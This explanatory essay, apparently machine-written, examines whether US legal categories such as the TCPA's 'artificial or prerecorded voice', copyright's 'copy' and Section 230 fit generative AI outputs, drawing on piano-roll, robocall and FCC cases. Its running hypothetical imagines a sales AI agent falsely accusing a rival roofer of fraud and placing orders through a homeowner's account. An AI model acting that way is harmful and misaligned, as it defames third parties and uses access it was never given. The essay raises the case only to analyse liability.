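# Whether legal categories written for recorded media fit generative AI outputs

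## Recordings, generated outputs, and what it means for a legal category to fit

Generative AI models produce text, images or sound on request, such as a chatbot's reply to a question, a picture that matches a description, or one side of a telephone conversation. When this output harms someone, or someone wants to own it, lawyers turn first to existing law. Legislators and judges shaped much of that law around live speakers, printed works and recordings.

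A legal category is a word or phrase on which a legal result depends. For example, whether something counts as a "copy" of a song can determine whether the person who made it without permission owes the song's owner money. "Artificial or prerecorded voice", "information provided by another", "publication", "author", "product" and "access" are also legal categories. Judges now have to decide whether each one covers what a generative AI model produces. Much of the litigation is American, though German, British, Canadian and EU law has sometimes differed.

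### Recording and generation

A recording captures sounds or images once and stores them in a form that a machine can replay unchanged. The piano roll, a strip of perforated paper that makes a player piano sound the notes of a tune, shows this process clearly. In the Supreme Court's *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), Justice William Day described how manufacturers made the rolls. An arranger used the printed score to mark on paper where the holes should go. An operator cut the holes by hand, and the corrected sheet became "the original". Workers used it as a stencil to make a master, from which a perforating machine produced the rolls for sale. A manufacturer could also fit a piano with a device that captured a pianist's playing as a perforated pattern. Either way, every roll from one master carried the same notes in the same order. The person operating the player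 piano could affect how well the tune sounded but could not make the roll play a different tune.

Digital files work the same way. In *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a text message that the committee sent in October 2020 with a video of Ivanka Trump attached. The video was a single stored file, so anyone who received and played it would have heard the same words. A court can obtain a recording, play it, and find out who made it and who sent it.

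A language model computes its text on request instead of playing a recorded file. HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peek Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025) quotes the U.S. Copyright Office's definition of a language model as a statistical model of language that gives "the probability of the next word given all the preceding words". Developers train the model on a very large body of text and score it on how well it predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training produces a large set of numbers called weights. When a request arrives, the software uses the weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

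Suppose that after the words "Your roof needs" the model assigns a 50 percent probability to "replacing", 30 percent to "repairs", and the rest to other words. Two runs may well draw different words, and the word drawn affects everything after it. If two runs had a 90 percent chance of agreeing at each step, the chance that they would still agree after 100 steps is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000. Voice systems either generate audio in similar steps or pass the model's words to a second model that converts them to speech. That second model can imitate a particular person's voice, producing a voice clone.

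The contrast between recordings and generated outputs has limits. An operator can set the software to pick the most likely token every time, which makes repeated answers nearly identical, and models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text. A generated clip that someone saves and plays to ten thousand people is a recording like any other. Live generation differs because nobody has decided on the words before the listener hears them.

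It is also harder to name the person who chose the words of a generated output. The provider makes the model or service, the deployer is the business that uses it, and the user gives it instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users when they conflict. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should follow developers and users except where an instruction falls into a category that calls for refusal or a safer answer. OpenAI also expects a model acting as an agent to fill in details that the instructions leave out. Other deployments divide control differently. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) mentions guardrails that block certain outputs and varying degrees of control for end users. So the provider, the deployer and the user may each have shaped a sentence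 that none of them wrote or saw in advance.

### What the older laws protect

Four bodies of US law come up most often. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) protects telephone privacy by restricting automated and recorded-voice calls. Section 230, passed in 1996, protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. For a limited time, copyright protects original works from being copied without the owner's permission. Defamation law protects a person's reputation against false statements of fact made to others.

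Each of these categories rests on an assumption about where words come from. The Ninth Circuit traced the TCPA's voice rules to the nuisance of answering a call and hearing a recording instead of a live person, and a machine that converses does not obviously fit either description. Section 230 depends on a division between the service and someone else who supplied the content. Copyright presupposes an author. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), by two lawyers at White & Case, notes that defamation law presumes a human speaker whom the plaintiff can identify. It lists the elements of a claim as a false and damaging factual statement, its publication to someone other than the person it concerns, fault on the defendant's part, and resulting harm. Fault is the awkward element because it concerns a state of mind. The two lawyers expect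 courts to ask instead whether the company was reckless in designing or deploying the model, or in leaving a falsehood uncorrected after notice.

### Three ways of reading an old statute

Judges have already faced a version of this problem with text messages. Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) in 1991, a year before the first text message was sent. In 2026, two federal appeals courts considered whether a text is a "call" under the Act. A 2025 Supreme Court ruling had freed lower courts from having to follow the reading of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act.

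One way to decide whether a legal category fits is to ask what its words ordinarily meant when Congress passed them. The Seventh Circuit did this in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, a suit by people who kept getting marketing texts for home sleep tests after replying "STOP". They relied on a provision that lets a person sue over more than one "telephone call" in twelve months. According to Kirkland & Ellis's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Calls”* (2026), damages are up to $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful, which can add up to a great deal of money in a class action. Burke Warren, another law firm, reports in *Text, Don't Call* that the judges consulted dictionaries of the period and found that a telephone was an instrument for reproducing sounds at a distance and a call was an attempt to communicate by telephone. They therefore read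 "telephone call" to mean communication by sound, and the plaintiffs lost.

A word read with its 1991 meaning can still apply to later machines. The Seventh Circuit accepted that a statute's meaning stays fixed while "new applications may arise in light of changes in the world". A voice call over the internet is still communication by sound, and so is a call from a machine that generates its speech.

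Judges can still reach opposite answers when they rely on dictionaries. In *Howard*, the Ninth Circuit used a 1981 dictionary to conclude that a text is a call, because to call is to communicate, or try to, with a person by telephone. The Seventh Circuit distinguished earlier text-message cases because they arose under a different subsection of the Act. That explains only part of the disagreement, since one of the two provisions in *Howard* also uses the phrase "telephone call", and the Ninth Circuit treated the text as a call under both. Kirkland & Ellis reports that trial courts have divided over the do-not-call provision since the 2025 Supreme Court ruling, and thinks the conflict between the two appeals courts makes Supreme Court review more likely. Another law firm, Kelley Drye, describes two trial-court decisions that adopted the narrower reading, one from Georgia in February 2026 and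 one from Florida in March.

A judge can also interpret a statute by its purpose, the harm Congress meant to stop, but must choose how broadly to state that purpose. The Ninth Circuit described the TCPA's purpose as protecting privacy, which an unwanted text disturbs. The Seventh Circuit pointed to a narrower concern, Congress's finding that telemarketing calls can tie up lines people need in an emergency, and noted that spam texts pose no such risk. Judges also differ in how much weight they give purpose. The Ninth Circuit used it only to choose among meanings the text already permitted.

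Reasoning by analogy means comparing a new thing with one whose legal treatment is settled. For example, the Ninth Circuit likened the intrusion of a text message, which lights up the screen and makes the phone buzz or chime, to the ringing of an incoming call. The outcome depends on which feature the judge chooses to compare. An AI voice that answers questions resembles a live caller because it responds, but it also resembles a recorded message because no human is on the line.

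A plaintiff can win on a statute's nouns and still lose the case. Jacob Howard, who received the Ivanka Trump video, persuaded the court that the text was a call and that the video contained a voice. He lost on the verbs because he had to tap the screen to hear the video, so the court held that the committee had not *made* the call *using* the voice. One judge dissented, and the privacy group EPIC, which had filed a brief in the case, criticized the result in *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents “Choose to Listen” Exemption* (2026).

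### The piano roll and the meaning of "copy"

White-Smith owned the copyright in two songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe", and sued the Apollo Company, which sold player pianos and rolls that played the songs. Manufacturers in the United States made between a million and a million and a half rolls in 1902. White-Smith argued that copyright protected the composer's arrangement of notes in every form that could make it audible. Apollo replied that the statute protected only a tangible thing, the printed sheet, against duplication.

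The Supreme Court sided with Apollo, using more than one of the methods above. For the ordinary meaning of a copy of a musical composition, the justices adopted an expert's definition, "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". According to most of the testimony, even skilled roll makers could not read a roll as a musician reads a score, so the justices concluded that a roll was not a copy. They also reasoned by analogy to the music box. If a roll infringed, so would a music-box cylinder, and they doubted that Congress had meant to let publishers suppress music boxes by injunction. Finally, they drew an inference from Congress's silence, since it had amended the copyright statute several times after lower courts ruled for the makers of mechanical music, without disturbing those rulings.

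The justices recognized that manufacturers could use composers' music without paying for it, but Justice Day wrote that this was a matter for the legislature. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes went along with the result because of the earlier decisions, but he thought the law's purpose pointed the other way. He reasoned that the law rewards a composer for inventing a particular arrangement of sounds, so in principle anything that mechanically reproduces that arrangement should be a copy. If the statute was too narrow for that, he argued, Congress should widen it.

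Congress did so about a year later. The Copyright Act of March 1909 was the first to recognise rights over mechanical reproduction, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *The Compulsory License Provisions of the U.S. Copyright Law*. For music, Congress limited the new right with a compulsory licence, which lets others make recordings without the owner's consent if they pay a fee. Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* treats the licence as a response to the decision. Congress acted quickly partly because a general overhaul was already on the way when the piano-roll problem arose. The House Committee on Patents noted in *The House Report on the Copyright Act of 1909* that specialists had been urging a complete revision for years. A court that leaves a gap for the legislature today cannot count on the same timing.

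Later drafters responded with broader wording. Today's statute, as printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Law of the United States*, defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed". People need only be able to perceive the work "with the aid of a machine or device", so the objection that nobody could read a piano roll no longer applies. The definition still requires fixation, the capture of a work in some lasting physical or digital form.

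### Three tests of fit

Disagreements about whether an old legal category fits a generated output are easier to follow if three tests are kept separate. The **wording** test is whether the law's text, read by one of the methods above, covers the output. The **reason** test is whether the harm or interest that led to the law is present. The **reach** test is whether liability falls on a party able to prevent the harm.

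Piano rolls fell outside copyright only because of the statute's wording. The reason for copyright still applied, at least on Holmes's account of it, and the majority did not deny that composers were going unpaid. Copyright could also have been enforced against Apollo, which made and sold the rolls and could have bought a licence or stopped. A new statutory right was therefore enough to close the gap.

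A legal category can fit generated output in its wording but not in its purpose. A person who cannot speak and phones a neighbour through a speech synthesiser is using an artificial voice in the plain sense of the words, yet the call is nothing like the nuisance Congress had in mind. In other cases both the wording and the purpose fit, but liability falls on a small business that cannot change how the model behaves, or on a provider that knew nothing of the particular use. A better definition of "voice" or "copy" would not fix that, because the problem is who controls what. The provider can change training and filters for every customer at once, while the deployer decides whom to call, with what instructions and in whose voice. Often each could have prevented part of the harm.

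### A running example

A roofing firm signs up for an AI agent, a system that uses a model and tools to take steps toward a goal, and an employee instructs it to find customers. The agent telephones a homeowner in a voice close to a well-known actor's. The homeowner interrupts with questions about prices and materials, and the agent answers them live. When a competing roofer comes up, the agent falsely says that the competitor was sued for fraud. It then orders materials through the homeowner's account on a shop's website.

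Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* reports a proposed class action in a Texas federal court that accuses a Michigan law firm and two affiliates of violating federal and Texas law by using an AI-generated telemarketing campaign to find clients.

If the roofing firm had hired a performer to record a sales pitch and played the recording to a list of numbers, the legal questions would be simpler. The TCPA's phrase "prerecorded voice" would plainly describe the message. Any lie about the rival would have been in a script that somebody wrote and the firm could have checked, and a recording cannot place an order. A log may preserve every word of the agent's call, but nobody at the firm or the model's provider approved the sentence about fraud, and the next homeowner might never hear it. The voice, the claim about the rival and the order each involve a different legal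 category.

| Part of the call | Words in dispute |
|---|---|
| The agent telephones and speaks | "Artificial or prerecorded voice" |
| It accuses the rival of fraud | "Information provided by another"; "publication" and "fault" |
| It composes the sales pitch | "Author" |
| It sounds like the actor | "Copy" and "sound recording" |
| The homeowner loses money by relying on it | "Speech" or "product" |
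| It uses the homeowner's account | "Person" and "access" |

Some answers depend on facts the example leaves open, chiefly whether the homeowner had agreed to receive automated calls, whether the homeowner authorised the order, and whether the shop allows software agents to use its customers' accounts.

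## "Artificial or prerecorded voice": telephone calls and broadcasts

The roofing firm in the running example may telephone homeowners using software that sounds human. Under US law, the main question is whether the homeowner consented to the call beforehand. Consent is required only if the software speaks in an "artificial or prerecorded voice", a phrase that Congress put in the TCPA in 1991 without defining it.

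### The prohibitions and the price of a call

Two provisions of the TCPA use the phrase, both in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*. Section 227(b)(1)(A) makes it unlawful "to make any call" to certain numbers "using any automatic telephone dialing system or an artificial or prerecorded voice". These include emergency lines, patients' rooms in hospitals and, most important today, cellphones. Section 227(b)(1)(B) makes it unlawful "to initiate any telephone call to any residential telephone line" while "using an artificial or prerecorded voice to deliver a message". Neither provision covers emergency calls or calls to people who have given "prior express consent".

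The FCC can exempt more kinds of calls to home lines than to cellphones. For home lines, it may exempt any call without a commercial purpose, as well as commercial calls that contain no unsolicited advertisement and do not harm privacy. For cellphones, it may exempt only calls that cost the recipient nothing, subject to conditions that protect privacy. The same message from a political campaign can therefore be lawful on a home line and unlawful on a cellphone.

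Damages are similar to those in the do-not-call cases: actual losses or $500 per violation, whichever is greater, and up to three times that if the caller acted willfully or knowingly. If the roofing firm's agent calls 1,000 cellphones without consent, the firm owes $500,000 (1,000 × $500), or up to $1.5 million if the violations were willful or knowing. If the firm can show that 300 of those people had consented, the range falls to between $350,000 and $1.05 million. Recipients don't have to prove any financial loss, and the amount is the same whether the agent told the truth or lied.

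Jacob Howard, who sued over the Ivanka Trump video, used his cellphone as his home line, so he claimed that a single text violated both provisions and sought at least $500 for each violation.

### The FCC's 2024 ruling

In November 2023 the FCC asked for comments on AI and unwanted calls. It answered the main legal question the following February in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a declaratory ruling, which explains how existing law applies rather than creating new law. The law firm Cooley noted in *FCC: AI-Generated Robocalls Illegal Under the TCPA* (2024) that the ruling therefore took effect immediately.

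The FCC began with the word "artificial". It reasoned that voice cloning "artificially simulates a human voice" and that the resulting messages are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". It noted that the Ninth Circuit had described an artificial voice as including "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence". That description comes from *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023), a case about silent text messages, so it was an aside. It shows how three appellate judges understood "artificial voice", but it did not decide anything about AI callers.

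The FCC read "prerecorded" more narrowly, concluding that a call uses a prerecorded voice when the AI technology communicates through prerecorded messages. If the roofing firm generates one sales pitch, saves it and plays it to 1,000 homeowners, the voice is both artificial and prerecorded. An AI agent that composes each answer during the conversation plays no prerecorded message. Even if its voice was cloned from a recording of an actor, the homeowner never hears that recording. Coverage of live conversations therefore depends entirely on the word "artificial".

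The FCC also rejected any exception for technology claimed to be equivalent to a live agent. It relied on a 2020 ruling about soundboards, systems that let a call-centre worker listen to the person on the line and click on recorded clips to reply. Two companies had asked the FCC to treat such calls differently from ordinary recorded ones. The agency refused, ruling that the statute still covered the calls even though a live worker chose the clips.

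An AI caller is easier to classify than a soundboard. The soundboard companies could at least point to a person who listened and chose what to play. If that was not enough, software with nobody on the line has a weaker claim to count as a live agent. But the 2020 ruling is not a strong foundation by itself. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Denies TCPA Petitions from NorthStar Alarm* records it as a bureau's decision, not the commissioners'. A National Law Review commentary, written while the question was still open, argued that earlier FCC statements treated a call as prerecorded only if it was entirely prerecorded and lacked human interaction. It also cited a 1995 Ninth Circuit case, *Moser v. FCC*, as suggesting that a live agent could play a taped message without triggering the TCPA.

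The ruling requires callers to obtain consent before using a generated voice. Under the FCC's rules, callers who advertise this way must also get that consent in writing, identify themselves at the start of the message, and offer a way to opt out. The FCC announced the unanimous vote under the headline "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", which is an overstatement because these calls are lawful when the recipient has agreed to them. The commissioners accepted that some AI calls are neither deceptive nor annoying and left consumers to decide which ones they want.

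Twenty-six state attorneys general supported the FCC's reading and no commenter opposed it. That made the ruling easy to adopt, but nobody had presented the agency with the best arguments against it before courts became free to disagree.

### The ruling after *McLaughlin*

That freedom came from a case in which McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, sued the healthcare company McKesson over unsolicited faxed advertisements, which the TCPA also restricts. During the case the FCC concluded that the statute did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the lower courts treated that conclusion as binding. In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation* summarises the holding as requiring trial judges to interpret a statute themselves while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect".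 Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That District Courts Are Not Bound By Agency Interpretations* (2025) quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh's conclusion, for the majority, that judges may assess "whether an agency's interpretation of the relevant statute is correct".

A company that faces a TCPA suit over AI calls can now argue that the FCC's 2024 ruling was wrong. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) predicted that this argument would fail. It conceded that a conversational system might not be "prerecorded" but saw no viable argument that an AI-generated call is not "artificial".

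For an AI agent that places a call and speaks first, that prediction looks right. Congress wrote "artificial *or* prerecorded", and a judge will normally try to give each word its own meaning. If "artificial" meant only recordings, it would add nothing. The word also had an obvious application in 1991, because text-to-speech machines already existed. Digital Equipment Corporation had sold one, DECtalk, since 1984. A judge who reads the statute by its ordinary meaning at enactment, as the Seventh Circuit did with "telephone call", could treat a modern voice model as a better version of a technology Congress had in mind.

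A defendant could still argue that AI-generated speech is not a "voice". In *Trim*, the Ninth Circuit adopted a 1989 dictionary definition of the word as a sound "formed in or emitted from the human larynx in speaking", and software has no larynx. But this argument fails because the statute covers an "artificial" voice, which need not come from a larynx, just as an artificial flower need not have grown.

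Section 227(b)(1)(B) gives defendants somewhat more room to argue, because it applies only to a voice used "to deliver a message". A company might argue that an agent that asks about the state of someone's roof and answers questions is holding a conversation, not delivering a message. The argument is weak if the agent is selling something, because a sales pitch is a message even when the listener interrupts it. It would be stronger for a call that only gathers information, such as a survey. It fails for calls to cellphones, because section 227(b)(1)(A) does not contain the words "to deliver a message".

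Whether AI calls fall within the TCPA's purpose is a closer question than whether they fall within its wording. Congress found that people consider automated or prerecorded calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy, "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". An agent that listens, answers and hangs up when asked avoids some of what made recordings maddening. If the homeowner cannot tell it from a human telemarketer, who needs no consent under these two provisions, the call itself may be no more intrusive. The difference in volume is still a good reason to treat the two differently. A firm that employs people to make calls has to pay for every hour they talk, which limits how many homes it disturbs, and software removes most of that limit. The FCC did not make this argument, but a court deciding the question afresh would do well to consider it.

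Other parts of the FCC's regime depend much more on the agency's own authority, and courts have begun to discard them. Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* describes a suit over prerecorded calls by Bradford, a customer of the pest-control company Sovereign Pest, who sought $36,000 in statutory damages for himself and millions of dollars for other customers. He relied on the FCC's requirement of written consent for telemarketing, but the statute mentions only "prior express consent", and the Fifth Circuit ruled for the company. In that circuit, which includes Texas, the roofing firm could defend its 1,000 calls by showing that people had consented aloud. An AI agent that records its calls could easily collect such consents.

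Courts do not yet appear to have decided whether a live, conversational AI caller uses an artificial voice. The proposed class action in Texas over AI calls that sought clients for mass-injury lawsuits may give a court the chance to decide. For now, the statute's text and a passing remark by an appeals court support the FCC's view, but no judgment after full argument does.

### Where the words strain

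A chatbot's text messages do not use an "artificial voice" in the statutory sense. In *Risher v. Adecco*, a trial court rejected the theory that a recruitment chatbot's texts did so, and the judges in *Trim* confirmed that "voice" requires audible sound. The plaintiff in *Trim* had argued that the word could mean any medium of expression, as when a party becomes the voice of the workers. The judges replied that people do not ordinarily understand a word in every sense a dictionary allows.

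The consent rule for artificial voices therefore applies when a model speaks to a homeowner by phone, but not when the same model sends the same sentences by text. The ban on automatic dialling fills little of this gap, because it covers only equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", which a firm with a list of customers does not need. In the Seventh Circuit, plaintiffs also cannot sue over texts under the do-not-call provision. A persistent AI agent that texts people may be just as intrusive as one that phones, so much of the reason for the law still applies to texts, even though the wording on voices does not cover them.

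A call that begins with a human raises a different problem after *Howard*. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the Republican National Committee because it read "make" and "initiate" as referring to how a call starts. Judge Daniel Collins wrote for the majority that, since "using an artificial or prerecorded voice" modifies those verbs, the TCPA limits only the use of such voices "to begin a call". The committee had begun its call with text and a silent file.

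Judge Collins supported this reading with an example. A business representative telephones a customer, talks for a while, and puts the customer on hold, where a recorded announcement plays. If any use of a recorded voice during a call were enough to violate the law, the representative would have broken it. Hold music would also be unlawful, but only if it included singing. He thought it absurd to suppose that Congress wanted these results.

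Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the majority had rewritten "to make any call using" a prerecorded voice as "to begin any call using" one, and that judges may not add words to a statute because the result seems wiser. She also thought the decision contradicted *Loyhayem v. Fraser Financial* (2021), in which the same court held that the TCPA covers "any call" made with a prerecorded voice, regardless of content. She reasoned that the text was the call and the video was its content. The majority answered that *Loyhayem* concerned what a recorded message was about, not whether the caller had used a recording to make the call.

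Their disagreement matters for AI agents. An agent that dials the homeowner and says hello is plainly using its voice to begin the call. But if an employee of the roofing firm says "Hello, this is Dan, one moment please" and switches the line to the agent, which talks for ten minutes, the two readings differ. Under the majority's rule, Dan's voice began the call, while under Judge Rawlinson's reading, the firm made a call using an artificial voice.

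In the majority's example of a permitted hand-over, a live caller first asked whether the recipient was willing to hear a recording. A later court could confine the rule to that situation, in which the recipient has in effect consented. Without a limit of this kind, a firm in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers could avoid the consent requirement by having a person greet the recipient before the recording plays. The soundboard ruling does not clearly prevent this, because the FCC was considering calls *initiated* with a recorded voice. The dissent's reading would prevent it, but would also restrict on-hold messages, which was the majority's worry.

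A voicemail message is not "prerecorded" if the caller speaks it during the call, even though the recipient later plays back a recording. The Ninth Circuit distinguishes such a message from a robocall left on the machine, where the recording existed before the call. In *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2022), the FCC applied the statute to "ringless voicemail", which puts a message in the mailbox of a cellphone. Iryna (2026), in *DENIED!: Abstrakt Stuck in TCPA Suit Based on “Voicemail Drops”*, reports that a court let a claim proceed against a company that promoted software for sending stored messages to people who do not pick up. An AI agent that composes its message on reaching voicemail resembles a live caller in its timing, but its voice is still artificial.

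The hardest case is probably a live person who speaks through a cloned voice. Suppose a call-centre worker talks normally while software changes her voice into that of a well-known actor. The FCC's main reason for calling a cloned voice artificial was that no person is speaking the words, and here a person is speaking them. But the ruling also covers technologies that resemble a real person's voice to make it appear that this person is on the line, as the software does here.

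The statute's wording permits either answer, since the sound is synthetic but the speech is human. The law's purpose favours excluding the call, because the homeowner has a live person to talk to and the worker can make only one call at a time. If the voice belongs to someone the homeowner trusts, the harm is deception, and the actor may have a separate claim based on rights in a person's voice.

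The FCC faced a benign version of this problem with people who cannot speak and use a synthesiser on the telephone. Its *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a set of proposed rules with the same title as the February ruling, would exempt calls by people with speech or hearing disabilities, provided the calls carry no advertising. The FCC did not argue that these calls fall outside the wording of the Act. It expected few of them, mostly to friends and family.

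When a customer phones a company and an AI answers, the TCPA does not apply. The FCC stated in the same proposal that the restrictions cover only outbound calls that the caller "made" or "initiated". An airline can therefore use an artificial voice on its helpline without callers' consent. This fits the law's purpose because the customer chose to call, but the statute does not help customers who want to speak to a person.

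All these distinctions depend on the recipient knowing what was on the other end of the line. According to Manatt's *Timing, Content and ‘Unnatural’ Voice Allegations Keep TCPA Suit Alive*, the plaintiff in *Blair v. Assurance IQ* survived a motion to dismiss by describing the speaker's unnatural tone, cadence and timing. The judge dismissed the claim for triple damages, however, because nothing in the complaint suggested a willful violation. In a 2026 decision described by the National Law Review, the plaintiff lost because the only other voice in his complaint belonged to a live person. As voice models improve, fewer recipients will be able to write a complaint like Blair's. Some will never suspect they have a claim, and others will sue over calls that a human made.

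### Nuisance and deception: the New Hampshire call

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It urged them to "save" their votes for the general election. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the message, which someone else made with voice-cloning software. Kramer's side then stored and replayed the generated voice, so it was both artificial and prerecorded.

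The call was harmful because it deceived people about who was speaking and whether they should vote. Neither deception matters under the TCPA's voice provisions, which prohibit calls in a cloned voice, whether truthful or false, unless the recipient consented or an exemption applies.

The League of Women Voters of New Hampshire and others sued Kramer and several companies under the TCPA. According to the National Law Review, two of the companies argued that they had not "initiated" the calls and that these were campaign-related calls, which the rules allow to landlines without consent. In March 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the claims. The exemption defence shows the mismatch, because a company accused of helping to impersonate a president could argue that the message was allowed as political speech.

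In September 2024, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids transmitting misleading caller identification with intent to defraud or cause harm. The fine was for displaying a number associated with a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, not for using an artificial voice. The Act would have applied equally if a hired impressionist had recorded the script. Lingo Telecom, the telephone company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million over its failure to follow the rules for authenticating caller identification.

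New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with felony voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanour. He testified that he had wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI. His defence also relied on the facts that the national party had not sanctioned the primary and that Biden's name was not on the ballot. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count. It is unclear from the verdict which argument persuaded the jurors, so the acquittal is poor evidence that cloned voices fall outside election law. It does illustrate how much harder a deception case can be to win than a case about consent.

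In 2020 Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman arranged calls to tens of thousands of people in largely Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. The FCC fined them $5,134,000 under the TCPA. It did not have to prove that the warnings were false or that anyone believed them. The consent rule could be used against election fraud because the recipients had not agreed to the calls.

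The TCPA's reach suits nuisance calls, because whoever places them chooses the list and the script and can stop. Responsibility for deception is spread more widely, since the maker of the cloning software can refuse to copy a politician's voice and a telephone company can refuse to vouch for a false number. The FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, turned to the telephone companies in June 2024, when she wrote to AT&T and others to ask what they were doing about fraudulent political robocalls that use AI.

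### Disclosure and the political exemption

The rules that the FCC proposed in August 2024 dealt with deception more directly. They would have defined an "AI-generated call" as an outbound call in which the caller uses computational technology or other machine learning, including predictive algorithms and large language models, to produce a text or an artificial or prerecorded voice. Because the definition includes text, it covers more than "voice", though the proposed duties for texts applied only to messages sent with an automatic dialling system.

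Callers would have had two new duties. When asking for consent to artificial or prerecorded calls, they would have to make clear that these might include AI-generated calls. They would also have to disclose any AI-generated voice at the beginning of each call. Existing rules require callers to identify themselves but not to disclose the technology they use.

The FCC asked whether it needed a definition at all, since it had already decided that cloned voices were artificial. It also asked whether separate consents for AI and other automated calls would confuse people, and whether companies that had collected millions of consents should have to collect them again. The proposed definition is broad. "Computational technology" could describe the talking computers of the 1980s, so a call from a pharmacy's old reminder system might require an AI warning. Still, a disclosure at the start of the call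 would address the problem Blair's lawsuit exposed, because the recipient would no longer have to guess from the speaker's cadence whether the voice was artificial.

On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, petitioned the FCC to exempt political calls to cellphones from the consent rule, even when the voice is recorded or AI-generated. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) reports that the petition proposed limits on the number of calls and a right to opt out. Those conditions follow the statute, which requires any such exemption to specify who may call, whom they may call and how often.

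The group's president, David McIntosh, argued that the FCC should treat a conversation with a voter at least as well as it already treats automated calls about deliveries, bank accounts and medical appointments. The Club also said that AI voices would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three active commissioners, who predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Some laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warned that the change could weaken a major deterrent.

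McIntosh's comparison has some force, since political speech receives strong constitutional protection. But a delivery notice goes to someone who ordered a parcel, while a campaign may want to call everybody. Political callers made a version of the free-speech argument to the Supreme Court in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), challenging the cellphone ban because Congress had exempted calls to collect government debts. The Court struck out the exemption and left the ban in place. Harper's objection is stronger, given what happened to Kramer and to Wohl and Burkman. Without a consent requirement for political calls, enforcers would have to rely on laws that require proof of deceit or intimidation.

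The FCC took comments on the request and could have ruled before the midterm elections of 3 November. On 20 October the petition was still pending.

### Broadcast advertisements

Voters can also hear a politician's cloned voice on radio or television. In July 2024 the FCC proposed a rule that would have required disclosure of AI-generated content in political advertisements but would not have banned it. Stations would have had to ask each buyer whether an advertisement contained such content, announce on the air if it did, and note this in the political file, a public record of political advertising that stations already keep online. The proposal also covered cable and satellite companies.

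The commissioners had split along party lines on whether to put the proposal forward. The FCC did not adopt it before the 2024 election, and in January 2025 Brendan Carr, one of the two Republicans who had voted against it, became chairman. Carr had questioned the FCC's legal authority and objected that voters would see a warning on a television advertisement but none on the identical advertisement on a streaming service or social network, and might conclude that the unlabeled version was genuine.

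He had a point about coverage. The Communications Act defines broadcasting as the dissemination of radio communications "intended to be received by the public". The FCC licenses the stations that do this, so it can hold a station accountable for each advertisement. Social networks don't need such a licence to show videos. A chatbot's answer to a voter's question about a candidate is even further from the definition, since it goes to one person rather than the public.

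The proposed duties were also written for advertisements that exist before anyone sees them. A station can ask the buyer about a finished thirty-second spot and enter it in a file, but a campaign that generates a different message for each viewer has no single spot to ask about. FCC rules have long been based on the same assumption. One rule, written for taped programmes, required stations to announce that material was recorded if they presented it in a way that suggested it was live. A synthetic presenter that generates speech during the broadcast is live in that sense, so the rule would not have required an announcement.

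Even for broadcasts, stations are not always the right party to regulate, because federal law forbids them to censor advertisements by legally qualified candidates. A station that found a clone of an opponent's voice in such an advertisement could add a label but could not refuse to run it on that ground. The campaign that ordered the clone can prevent the harm, and it has the same control over the content whether it buys airtime or uploads the file to a website.

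## "Information provided by another": Section 230

The roofing firm's AI agent falsely told a homeowner that a rival roofer had faced a fraud suit. If the rival sues the company behind the model, the company may argue that it only runs an online service and that the words came from someone else. Section 230 has given websites that defense for thirty years when their users post unlawful content. The defense covers a chatbot's statement only if the statement counts as information provided by another person.

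### What the defence requires

Under Section 230(c)(1), no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider" (quoted by the law professor Eugene Volokh in *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, The Volokh Conspiracy). Under Section 230(f)(3), an information content provider is any person or entity that bears responsibility, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing information that reaches people over the internet or a similar service.

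Section 230 protects a company only if it provides or uses an interactive computer service, the lawsuit treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and someone else provided that information. If any of these conditions is not met, ordinary law applies, and the company may or may not be liable.

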